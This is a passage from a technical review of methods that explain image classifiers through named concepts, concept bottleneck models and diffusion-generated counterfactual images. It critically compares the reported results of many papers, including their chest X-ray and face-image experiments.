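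DeX's explanations also cannot include anything that the tags omit. One description mentioned six people around a dining table, but the tags were "dining table", "chairs", "cups", "bottle", "backpacks", "conversation" and "studies", so none of the 63 combinations could include the people, even if they were the reason for the label.

When Baia and Cavallaro grouped the explanations by topic, they found a bias in the data. Private images in PrivacyAlert were mostly about nudity, sex and intimate moments, whereas those in VISPR also included documents, smartphones and cars with visible number plates. A classifier trained only on PrivacyAlert might miss a photographed passport. But the tags come from the images, so grouping the tags of all private images might give similar topics without any classifier. The result is therefore better evidence about the datasets than about what the classifiers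 learned.

### Medical vocabulary

CLIP learned from general images and captions, so specialist terms are a harder test. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*, Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler (2024) adapted CounTEX to chest X-rays by replacing CLIP with CheXzero, a similar model for these images. They used 192 concepts, of which 174 were findings from an annotated X-ray collection and the rest were suggested by ChatGPT. Their method, CoCoX, is different from the fault-line method of the same name. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) also derived concept vectors from text to debug chest X-ray models, without collecting labelled examples.

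Sadashivaiah and colleagues asked what would change an X-ray's label from normal to enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) or collapsed lung (atelectasis). As a first check, they added the condition's name to the concepts. The name ranked first for 98% to 100% of the images, as it should. They ran this check only on a linear layer on top of CheXzero, so it did not involve the maps.

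They then removed the names and compared the top ten concepts with the main signs that radiologists had listed for an earlier study. The table gives the average share of those signs that appeared in the top ten, over 1,000 images:

| Condition | Linear layer on CheXzero | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pleural effusion | 100% | 78% | 81% |
| Atelectasis | 85% | 69% | 73% |

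Ten concepts picked at random would include any given sign only about 5% of the time, so the model connects the specialist terms with the right conditions. The perfect result for an enlarged heart is less impressive, because its only main sign was an increased ratio of heart width to chest width, which nearly defines the condition. Secondary signs had lower shares, from 25% to 66%. They included "older patients", which an X-ray doesn't show directly.

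Sadashivaiah and colleagues take the similarity of the concepts across classifiers as evidence that the method works for different architectures. The classifiers may well have learned the same signs, but the concepts would also be similar if they came mainly from CheXzero, which is the same for every classifier.

### Errors from the second model

CounTEX maps an embedding from the classifier into CLIP's space, changes it there, maps it back, and measures how the classifier responds. An error in either map or a bias in CLIP can therefore look like a property of the classifier.

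Kim, Oh and colleagues tested their maps on new ImageNet photographs. The squared error was 22% to 33% of the squared length of the correct embedding, compared with 68% to 77% for two different photographs of the same class. The maps clearly preserve a lot about the individual image, but after taking the square root, the error is still about half the embedding's length. These figures also don't measure how often the error changes the classifier's decision. A more direct check would send embeddings to CLIP's space and back with all the weights at zero, then count how many labels changed.

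Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, tested whether embeddings mapped from one model's space into another's are still classified correctly. They passed the mapped embeddings to the second model's final layer and compared the accuracy with that model's usual accuracy. Maps into CLIP's space worked well, but maps out of it retained less accuracy, which they attribute mainly to CLIP's smaller number of dimensions. They used only linear maps because a more flexible map might change what an embedding means. CounTEX needs a map out of CLIP's space, the harder direction, and uses flexible networks in both directions.

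Even perfect maps would not remove CLIP's own associations. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes spurious correlations as widespread in CLIP. Suppose captions often mention rhinoceroses and fields together, so that CLIP's direction for "field" also contains some "rhinoceros". Subtracting "field" could then lower a classifier's rhinoceros score even if the classifier ignored the background. Abid and colleagues planted known flaws in their classifiers, which let them rule out this kind of error for CCE in some cases. The studies of CounTEX, DeX and chest X-rays did not include such a test.

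A description can match an image without explaining the classifier's label. A simpler method, by Moayeri and colleagues, can be used to explain a label by returning the descriptions closest to the image's mapped embedding. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) shows that this method explained the label "cat" with "cushions", which were in the picture but irrelevant to the label. A follow-up, *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026), tested descriptions by moving a classifier's embedding slightly towards each one and checking whether the score of the predicted class rose. With a ResNet-50, the top description from Moayeri and colleagues' method lowered the score for 39% of images.

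Choosing descriptions by their effect on the score reduced this to 3.6%, which is unsurprising because the new method optimises what the test measures. The method also gave a plausible explanation for why the classifier had mislabelled a jay as a "little blue heron". It returned "wetland habitat", and most training photographs of that heron show wetlands.

A randomly chosen description lowered the score 85.5% of the time, which is more puzzling because AI models had generated all the candidates to fit the predicted class. Perhaps the classifier ignores most of the features people would expect it to use. But the test also relies on a map to CLIP, which may be turning many descriptions into the wrong directions.

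Other methods give the second model a smaller role. *LG-CAV* (2024) uses a vision-language model to guide the training of concept vectors in the classifier's own space. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to name and locate concepts, then fits them to the classifier's own activations so that concepts without support there have little influence. Its concepts scored 0.90 on ImageNet in a test that deletes the most important ones, compared with 0.94 for the best method without names. However, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that deletion tests do not measure faithfulness properly. It proposes a basic check that explanations built from random concepts score worse, and finds that earlier measures fail it.

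In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model only to find images that show a concept and the patches where it appears. They then hide those patches and measure how much the classifier's output changes, which requires no map. On celebrity faces, their ranking of concepts correlated with a reference ranking at 0.42 to 0.62, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for concept vectors learned from images. The reference ranking also came from hiding parts of images, which favours their method, although they ran a further experiment to address this.

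A vision-language model can still pick the wrong patches, for instance because its vectors for "baldness" and "male" are similar. Hiding patches cannot test a concept such as lighting, which has no particular location. Yamauchi and colleagues note that hiding patches also cannot separate a snake's body from its scaly texture, because both occupy the same pixels.

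## Classifiers that predict concepts first

The methods described so far look for concepts in classifiers that weren't trained to use them, so an inaccurate concept direction or a flaw in CLIP can make the explanation wrong. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts a list of named concepts first, then computes its decision from those predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this older idea for deep networks. One of the paper's models grades arthritis from a knee X-ray by estimating ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and then computing the grade from those estimates.

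One network, g, turns the input x into concept scores g(x), and a second, usually much smaller network, f, turns the scores into the output. Every training example needs a label y for the class and a label cⱼ for each concept. Joint training minimises the following sum over all examples:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

L_Y penalises errors in the predicted class, L_C penalises errors in the predicted concepts, and λ sets the weight of L_C. If λ is close to 0, the model is almost an ordinary classifier, and its concept scores need not match the labelled concepts. Koh and colleagues also tried independent training, in which f is trained on the true concept labels and receives g's predictions only after the two are joined.

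The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on X-rays. With 112 attributes and 200 species, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for the independent version. On X-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear classifiers that extracted the same attributes from an ordinary network, the technique behind concept vectors.

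### Overriding a concept

Since f receives only the concept scores, a user can replace one score, run f again and see how the prediction changes. This already provides a counterfactual explanation. In Koh and colleagues' example, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it "did not think the joint space was too narrow". Users can also correct mistakes this way. Supplying the true values of two concepts reduced the typical error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

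A user who asks "what if there were no bone spur?" has already chosen which concept to change. Finding the smallest override that changes the decision, however, requires a search. With 112 yes/no attributes, there are 6,216 pairs to try, 227,920 triples, and about 5 × 10³³ combinations in all.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model distinguishes crows from red-winged blackbirds by four yes/no attributes. It predicts "blackbird" if this margin is above 0:

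margin = 3 × red shoulder patch − 1.2 × thick beak − 0.8 × large body − 0.5

The fourth attribute, black wings, has a weight of 0 because both species have them. In one photograph, the model detects black wings, a thick beak, a large body and no red patch.

| Override | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | Crow |
| Remove black wings | −2.5 | Crow |
| Remove thick beak | −1.3 | Crow |
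| Remove large body | −1.7 | Crow |
| Add red shoulder patch | 0.5 | Blackbird |

Only the red shoulder patch changes the predicted species by itself, so the explanation is that the model would have predicted a red-winged blackbird if it had detected that patch. But the changed attributes describe a strange bird, with a crow's size and beak and a blackbird's shoulders. A real red-winged blackbird is smaller and has a thinner beak, so a plausible counterfactual would change the size and beak as well as the patch.

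### Learning to generate an alternative

Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a bottleneck model that generates the alternative concepts itself. They want one model to answer three questions. "What?" asks for the class, "how?" asks how the class would respond if a concept were different, and "why not?" asks which concepts would have led to another class that the user chooses. An ordinary bottleneck model can answer the first two. The new model handles the third as follows:

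1. A network turns the image into a code z, a list of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and spread depend on the image.
2. A concept predictor turns z into concepts c, and f turns the concepts into a class y.
3. The user picks another class y′. A further network takes z, c, y and y′ and produces a second code, z′.
4. The same concept predictor turns z′ into alternative concepts c′, and the same f computes their class, which should be y′.

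The explanation is the list of concepts that differ between c and c′. Concepts are correlated, as size and beak are in the illustration, so treating them as independent would be unrealistic. Storing a probability for every combination of concepts would be impractical, so the method uses codes instead.

During training, y′ is a random class for each image. In simplified notation, training maximises

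λ₁ log p(c | z) + log p(y | c) + λ₃ log p(y′ | c′) − λ₂ KL(q(z), p(z)) − λ₄ KL(q(z′), p(z′)) − λ₅ KL(q(z), q(z′)) − λ₆ KL(p(z), p(z′))

The first two terms reward correct concepts and a correct class. The third rewards validity, since it is high when the alternative concepts lead f to predict y′. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The model draws its two codes from q(z) and q(z′). The distribution p(z) is a standard bell curve, and p(z′) is a learned guess at the second code that does not use y′. The λ₂ and λ₄ terms keep each code near its expected distribution. The λ₅ and λ₆ terms pull the two codes together, so that the alternative stays close to the original.

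None of these terms measures how many concepts change. Similar codes should produce similar concepts, which favours explanations that change few concepts, but Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the fewest possible changes.

### Tests of the generated alternatives

The final version of the paper, from 2025, uses five datasets: simple drawn shapes, sums of two handwritten digits, birds, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and chest X-rays. An earlier version reports the following results for the first three. Dominici and colleagues compared their model with four existing counterfactual generators, which they applied to the concept scores of an ordinary bottleneck model. The table gives validity, the share of alternatives that produced the requested class:

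| Method | Shapes (7 concepts) | Digit sums (20) | Birds (118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayCon | 100% | 94.6% | 66.2% |
| C-CHVAE | 98.4% | 94.7% | 78.7% |
| VAE-CF | 100% | 82.0% | 95.2% |
| VCNet | 100% | 89.9% | 93.1% |
| Counterfactual bottleneck model | 100% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The new model did best on birds, where the search is hardest. But the methods in the table don't all explain the same classifier. The new generator was trained together with its classifier f, which should make the requested class easier to reach.

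BayCon and C-CHVAE search afresh for each explanation, and took up to a few hours on the birds. The new model took a few seconds, about as long as VAE-CF and VCNet. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of an ordinary bottleneck model, which scored 93.0% on bird species, compared with 94.4% for a network without a bottleneck. (These scores are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50%, so they are not comparable with Koh and colleagues' error rates.)

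Dominici and colleagues use "proximity" to mean closeness to the training examples, which Ahmed and colleagues treat as plausibility. The new model did well by this measure on all three datasets, while every baseline did poorly on at least one. Overlap between the generated concept lists and real ones is another measure of plausibility. On the shapes dataset, the new model's overlap was 25 percentage points higher than that of BayCon and VCNet.

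They measured closeness to the original by counting the changed concepts and comparing the average with the smallest average number of changes needed to reach a real example of the requested class. The new model came closest, or nearly closest, to this minimum. But because the measure compares averages, too many changes to one image can offset too few to another.

Training the generator and classifier together also changed the classifier. In a modified dataset of shapes, the class depended on shape, but colour matched the class in 85% of images. Changing the colour concepts had an average effect of 0.17 on an ordinary bottleneck model's prediction, about the same as changing a shape. In the jointly trained model, the effect of colour fell to 0.02 and the effects of the shapes rose to between 0.18 and 0.32. This is good for anyone building a classifier, but it means the explanations describe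 a different classifier from the one ordinary training would have produced.

The generator can also correct mispredicted concepts. If a user knows that the predicted class is wrong, they can enter the right one, and the model proposes concepts to match. Dominici and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping concept predictions and then supplying the true class. The proposed concepts were up to 78 percentage points more accurate than those of the baselines. Since the user already knows the class, the benefit is a corrected explanation. This benefit would be small for Koh and colleagues' bird data, because all birds of a species have the same concept labels and a lookup table could supply them.

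### What the bottleneck requires

The main benefit of a bottleneck is that the explanation is part of the computation. If f's only input is the concept scores, changing one score and running f again shows exactly how the output depends on that score.

For these classifiers, someone must choose the concepts and label them in the training images. Koh and colleagues found the bird labels so noisy that they gave every bird of a species the attributes most of its members had. Dominici and colleagues labeled the concepts for CIFAR-10 and the X-rays automatically, which saves labeling by hand but introduces another source of error. The model also has to be trained with a bottleneck from the start, so this approach does not explain a classifier already in use.

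Like a counterfactual for tabular data, an override shows how the model's prediction would change, but the real outcome may not change in the same way. In an example from Koh and colleagues, overriding "swelling" changes the predicted arthritis grade, even if making a patient's knee swell would not give them arthritis. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by arranging the concepts according to a model of real causes.

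### Leakage

A bottleneck explanation also depends on each score measuring the concept it is named after. Leakage occurs when a concept score contains information about the class, or about other concepts, that the concept's true value does not.

In the bird illustration, crows and blackbirds both have black wings, so the true value of "black wings" can't separate them. Suppose joint training produces a score of 0.95 for crows and 0.75 for blackbirds. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept predictions look perfect, but f can use the difference between the scores to separate the species. If a user then corrects a blackbird's score from 0.75 to 1, f may classify it as a crow.

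Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this kind of leakage for concept i as

max(0, (I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)) / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The predicted score is ĉᵢ and the true value is cᵢ. In the example, knowing the true value removes none of the uncertainty about the species and knowing the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

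Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01, and both predicted every concept and class correctly. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with λ = 0.1 did as well as an f trained on true concepts, but the model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage measure and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

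Training f independently and rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents leakage, because scores such as 0.75 and 0.95 both become 1. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a gentler method, which penalises the information that concepts carry about the image but preserves what they carry about the class. This method reduced leakage and improved accuracy in six families of bottleneck model.

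A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model's concepts explain its predictions. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark of several designs, one model scored almost zero because it predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores would therefore be useless as an explanation.

### Whether some leakage is harmless

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that useful models often have to leak information because concept lists are rarely complete. With only 22 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A hybrid model, which adds 500 unnamed numbers to the bottleneck, identified 73.3% correctly and predicted the named concepts about as well.

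Hybrid models often respond poorly to overrides. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this by adding a second classification loss to training, computed with every concept set to its true value. The hybrid model's accuracy then rose as users corrected concepts. On average, about 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 before the fix.

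On this account, leakage is "benign" if the unnamed numbers hold what the concepts miss (sufficiency) and information about each concept stays in that concept's own score (localisation). Espinosa Zarlenga adds that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, so leaky models are no worse in this respect. That seems wrong for counterfactual explanations, which describe the model rather than the bird. A model that uses only 22 attributes may classify species poorly, but those attributes fully explain its predictions. In the hybrid model, the change that alters the prediction may lie in the 500 unnamed numbers.

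Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The earlier paper had already warned that these two conditions were not enough on their own to make overrides safe, because the outcome also depends on how f uses the scores.

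In practice, people correct a few concepts and leave the rest, which can make a model worse. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 bird attributes. Testing all 2⁵⁰ sets of corrections was impossible, so they sampled 512 orders in which to correct the concepts one by one. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model was at some point worse than with no corrections.

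They then added a penalty for each single correction that increases the loss. This lowered the share to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. It also reduced the average worst-case harm by 93%, so the remaining harm was mostly small. But these corrections all changed concepts to their true values, whereas a counterfactual sets one or two concepts to values that are false for the image and leaves the unnamed numbers unchanged. That combination may be even less like the model's training data.

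## Showing the concept change as a realistic image

A list of concepts leaves the reader to imagine the changed picture. The main alternative is to generate a realistic image that is close to the original but that the classifier labels differently, so the reader can compare the two. Luss and colleagues did this with a GAN. Since 2022, researchers have mostly used diffusion models, which produce more realistic images and are easier to train.

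### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, its developers mix a photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. If aₜ is 0.64, the noisy image is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. A network receives the noisy image and learns to predict the noise ε. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. To edit an existing photograph, a researcher adds noise only up to an intermediate step, which destroys detail but keeps the layout, then removes the noise while steering the image towards another class.

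This steering, called guidance, often uses a classifier's gradient, the direction of change that most increases the probability of the target class. But ordinary classifiers learn from clean images, so their gradients on noisy images are unreliable. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks, and combines the two gradients.

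### Turning an attack into a visible edit

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use the diffusion model as a filter. They run a standard adversarial attack, which would normally produce invisible noise, but pass every candidate image through the diffusion model before the classifier receives it. The search solves

min over x′:  L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

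where F adds a little noise and removes it again, L is the classifier's error for the target class y′, and d is the distance from the original image x. Denoising wipes out the faint, fine-grained patterns that attacks usually exploit. The attack therefore has to make changes that survive the filter, such as altering the shape of a mouth. The classifier's weights stay the same.

The filter also makes changes unrelated to the target. When the target is a smile, denoising may alter the person's hairstyle. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which marks the areas that differ most from the original and regenerates only those. At each denoising step, it replaces everything outside the marked areas with an equally noisy copy of the original, so those parts of the final image match the original.

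On CelebA, the method flipped the smile label for 99.9% of faces. A separate network estimated that an average of 2.9 facial attributes changed, compared with 3.5 before the second stage and 3.7 for DiME, an earlier diffusion method by the same researchers. The success rate was lower on ImageNet, where it was 47% with the L1 distance and 81% with the straight-line distance for changes between zebras and sorrel horses.

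Jeanneret and colleagues then tested two of the explanations with photographs of real people. Many of the images that changed the label from "young" to "old" had an added frown, so they photographed someone with and without one, and the label changed as expected. Other images suggested that the classifier used high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of a smile. In the tests, it labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red makeup on the cheeks increased its confidence. These tests involved very few people, but they are good evidence because the diffusion model was not used to make the final photographs.

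However, the researchers had to browse the generated images, guess what the edits had in common and arrange the tests themselves. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) lists this as an open problem, since users who interpret the changes themselves may misunderstand them. If an edited face has a frown, greyer hair and a darker background, the viewer has to notice all three and still doesn't know which one changed the label.

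An image can be realistic without showing a meaningful change. In a user study by Augustin and colleagues, one image came from an older method that was supposed to turn a siamang into a gorilla but left the photograph unchanged. Participants rated the image realistic 80% of the time, but rated the change meaningful only 20% of the time.

### Guiding the edit with a few concepts

Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024), in *CoLa-DCE*, restrict the guidance so that only a few concepts can steer the edit. Their concepts are channels, internal units of the classifier that each respond to some pattern anywhere in the image. The method works as follows:

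1. It finds the reference photograph that the classifier represents most similarly to the original but labels differently. That label becomes the target class.
2. It computes the gradient for the target class at one layer, adds it up over all positions in each channel, and selects the k channels with the largest totals, ignoring sign.
3. During denoising, it sets the gradient of every other channel to zero before passing the gradient back to the image.
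4. Optionally, it also removes the gradient wherever it is weak, which confines each concept's change to part of the image.

The user sees the new image, example patches for each selected channel and a map of where each channel should change. In one example, a classifier mistook a brambling for a junco, another small bird. From the patches, Motzkus and colleagues concluded that the photograph lacked an orange chest, a slightly different feather pattern and a blue-grey head. Users still have to name the concepts themselves, and a channel may respond to several unrelated things.

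Motzkus and colleagues compared CoLa-DCE with LDCE, the diffusion method it builds on, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 20 concepts. They also ran LDCE with their new way of choosing the target class. FID measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a neural network extracts from them, so a lower value means the counterfactuals are more like the originals.

| Classifier | Method | Label flipped | FID | Pixel change (L1) |
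|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | LDCE | 85.1% | 55.5 | 12,458 |
| VGG16 | LDCE, new target | 95.6% | 45.6 | 12,443 |
| VGG16 | CoLa-DCE | 82.1% | 44.4 | 13,915 |
| ResNet-18 | LDCE | 84.6% | 55.9 | 12,518 |
| ResNet-18 | LDCE, new target | 95.7% | 46.3 | 12,465 |
| ResNet-18 | CoLa-DCE | 84.6% | 44.9 | 13,933 |
| ViT | LDCE | 83.3% | 59.5 | 12,533 |
| ViT | LDCE, new target | 91.7% | 53.2 | 14,028 |
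| ViT | CoLa-DCE | 84.7% | 53.2 | 14,003 |

Most of the improvement in FID comes from the choice of target. Limiting the concepts improves FID only slightly. It also lowers the flip rate by 7 to 14 percentage points and, for two of the three classifiers, increases the pixel change by about 12%. The reason to limit the concepts is therefore to make the explanation easier to read, but Motzkus and colleagues did not test with users whether it does.

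Motzkus and colleagues also lift the limit for the last 50 denoising steps. This raises the flip rate while FID stays about the same, and they saw no change in the image's content. But if more labels flip without a visible change, some of the flips must depend on details that the viewer can't see and the explanation doesn't list. They think adversarial patterns are unlikely, because a pattern would have to appear in the gradients of both the classifier and the diffusion model, but they concede that two models trained on the same images could learn the same shortcuts.

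### A concept bottleneck inside the generator

The concepts in CoLa-DCE have no names. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-VCE, which uses named concepts by placing a concept bottleneck in the middle of the denoising network. The first half of the network processes the noisy image, the bottleneck predicts the probability of each concept, and the second half uses those probabilities to help predict the noise. Training penalises errors in both the noise and concept predictions.

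The user requests a counterfactual by replacing the predicted probabilities with a target concept vector of zeros and ones. If the network predicts 0.1 for "smiling", 0.9 for "young" and 0 for "beard", the user can set the target vector to (1, 1, 0) to request the same young, beardless person with a smile.

At each step, C-VCE computes two noise predictions that pull the image in different directions. The first, v, moves it towards the target concepts:

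v = (1 + w) · ε(c′) − w · ε(c)

Here ε(c′) is the noise the network predicts with the target concepts, and ε(c) is what it predicts with the concepts it detected. The formula exaggerates the difference between them. With w = 3, which Oueslati and colleagues chose for their main results, predictions of 0.5 and 0.4 give 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8.

The second prediction, p, moves the image back towards the original, x̂:

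p = (xₜ − √aₜ · x̂) / √(1 − aₜ)

This is the formula for adding noise, solved for the noise. Removing p from the current noisy image would therefore recover the original exactly. (Both images here are compressed versions, which a separate decoder turns back into pixels at the end.)

Simply adding v and p together causes trouble near the end of the process, when √(1 − aₜ) approaches zero. The second term can then dominate and undo the edit. C-VCE avoids this with a mask M, which is 1 where the edit may happen and 0 elsewhere:

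noise to remove = M · v + (1 − M) · p

The method builds the mask M by estimating the clean image at each step and computing the gradient of the target concept's probability. M is 1 wherever the gradient exceeds a tenth of its largest absolute value. For a smile, the mask should cover the mouth and cheeks, while the rest of the face returns to the original. Each position follows either v or p, so the balance between changing the prediction and staying close to the original depends on w and the mask threshold. *MaskDiME* (2026) also uses a classifier's gradients to confine edits, but doesn't train a new model.

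Oueslati and colleagues tested C-VCE on CelebA against a single baseline, L-DVCE, a version of Augustin and colleagues' method that works on compressed images:

| Measure | C-VCE | L-DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipped | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Average absolute change (L1) | 0.0156 | 0.0227 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | 0.0389 | 0.0428 |
| Identity preserved | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Face detector failed | 2.4% | 3.8% |

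C-VCE reduced the L1 change by 31% but flipped slightly fewer labels, although the paper's abstract says it "matches or improves flip rates". Over a range of settings, however, C-VCE changed the images less for a given flip rate. L-DVCE's images also became much less realistic when the researchers pushed its flip rate towards 100%. They did not compare C-VCE with Jeanneret and colleagues' methods.

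A more basic limitation is that C-VCE does not search for the concepts that matter. Unlike Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, its network does not compute a decision from the concepts. The user asks for a smile, and a separate classifier checks whether the new face is smiling. The resulting explanation is that the classifier would have detected a smile if the person had smiled, which is the kind of circular statement Luss and colleagues tried to avoid.

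### Measuring what changed afterwards

Goldwasser and Hooker work in the opposite order, generating the image first and then measuring which named attributes changed. They find a code from which StyleGAN3 reproduces the original photograph, then adjust it in small steps that raise or lower the classifier's output until it reaches a chosen value, such as a 75% probability of "young". The search has no distance penalty to tune.

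To describe the change, they train a predictor gₐ for each attribute a and compute

φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / range of a

For a yes/no attribute, the range is 1, so if the predicted probability of makeup falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the score for makeup is −0.7. The predictors are linear models that work on the generator's codes, so training them takes little compute. When a classifier's label for one woman changed from young to old, the scores correctly showed whiter hair and less makeup. Averaged over 100 images, the scores linked youth, attractiveness and femininity with makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows.

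The scores cover only the attributes on the list. In one example, the edit that changed the classifier's output for gender also removed the person's hair below the ears, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so the scores did not reflect it. The closest label, "wavy hair", appeared among the top attributes instead. The generator also failed to reproduce some photographs accurately, changing one person's profile, another's eyes and another's hair before the search began.

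Even with a complete list, the scores measure how much each attribute changed, which may differ from how much it affected the classifier. If whiter hair and less makeup appear together, the classifier might have responded to only one of them. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used a separate network to measure the changes in counterfactual images of artificial animals made of blocks. All the properties that predicted the class (leg position, body colour and block shape) changed together, so a viewer could not tell from these images how much each one affected the classifier.

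Goldwasser and Hooker suggest restricting each step of the search to the directions of labelled attributes. The labels would then account for the whole change, but the search could no longer discover unlabelled attributes, such as shorter hair.

### Whose decision the image explains

Jeanneret et al., Motzkus et al., and Goldwasser and Hooker all use the gradients of a separate, already trained classifier to guide the search for images. If that classifier responded to different features, the search would produce different images, so the explanation is about the classifier, although the generator limits which images the search can reach.

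C-VCE's target concepts act through a predictor inside the generator. The paper is unclear about the role of any external classifier. Its overview figure shows one providing the gradient for the mask, but the text presents the method as a way to avoid relying on one. If an external classifier does provide the gradient, it influences where the edit happens, while the generator determines what appears there. The 97.9% flip rate shows that a separate classifier usually detects the change, but not that it uses the same concepts or that the edit is the smallest one that would change its decision.

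When Oueslati and colleagues asked for beards on women's faces, L-DVCE flipped the label for 75% of images and C-VCE for only 1.3%. They consider this a strength of C-VCE, because bearded women are rare in CelebA and L-DVCE's beards looked pasted on. But someone auditing a beard detector may want to know how it responds to a bearded woman, and C-VCE rarely produces one. Similarly, changing only "female" to "male" in the concept vector also removed makeup, because makeup and gender are correlated in the training data.

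*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses no classifier. Its method learns which features distinguish two sets of medical images, such as those of patients and healthy people, and swaps only those features. This makes the images less sensitive to a classifier's flaws, which helps when studying a disease but is a disadvantage when looking for those flaws. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) uses a classifier but penalises changes to spurious factors. If snow is one of those factors, the method is unlikely to reveal that a classifier recognises dogs by the snow around them.

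The same question applies to the second classifier in Augustin and colleagues' method. Motzkus and colleagues warn that some of the generated features may come from that classifier instead of the one being explained.

### Separating the classifier from the generator

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that these methods explain one black box with another. They propose a method without a generator. For each training image that the classifier labels as diseased, they find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce that label. To explain an image labelled healthy, they take the most similar diseased image and gradually move the healthy image's pixel values inside a small rectangle towards the values in the diseased image's set. If the label doesn't change, they try a larger rectangle.

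The method changed the label for 85% of 560 brain scans while staying within a fairly strict limit on visual difference. A diffusion-based method made larger changes and sometimes produced a completely different-looking scan or skin lesion. A GAN's counterfactuals resembled each other much more than the original images did, which suggests that it had learned one transformation and applied it to every image. But removing the generator also removes its pressure towards realistic images. Kelly and colleagues do not require their edits to look like disease, and have not yet tested whether clinicians find them useful.

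In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that even a small, realistic change can mislead, because it may exploit a local quirk of the classifier that reveals little about its general behaviour. Their method, SCE, follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier. It also blocks changes it has already used, so the next counterfactual has to show something different.

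In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) change one concept at a time with a method called DiDAE. It takes an image's embedding from a model such as CLIP, moves it along a single concept direction to the limit of the values seen in real images, and uses a diffusion model to turn the new embedding into an image. A simple linear copy of the classifier predicts which edits will change the label. An edit counts as verified only if the real classifier changes its label for the finished image and a new embedding of that image shows that the intended concept moved in the right direction.

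The check matters because many predicted flips fail. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats on images in which a jet of water indicated the class. The linear copy predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, of which 92 passed both checks. Another direction, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", would have ranked second without the check, with 309 predicted flips, but only four were verified.

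They also tested whether the counterfactuals helped repair a classifier that confused blond hair with being female. Retraining with DiDAE's images removed about 36% of the classifier's remaining error, compared with 23% for SCE and 7% for Jeanneret and colleagues' 2023 method. The last two figures come from single runs because those methods are slow. SCE did better than DiDAE in a similar test on simple drawn squares.

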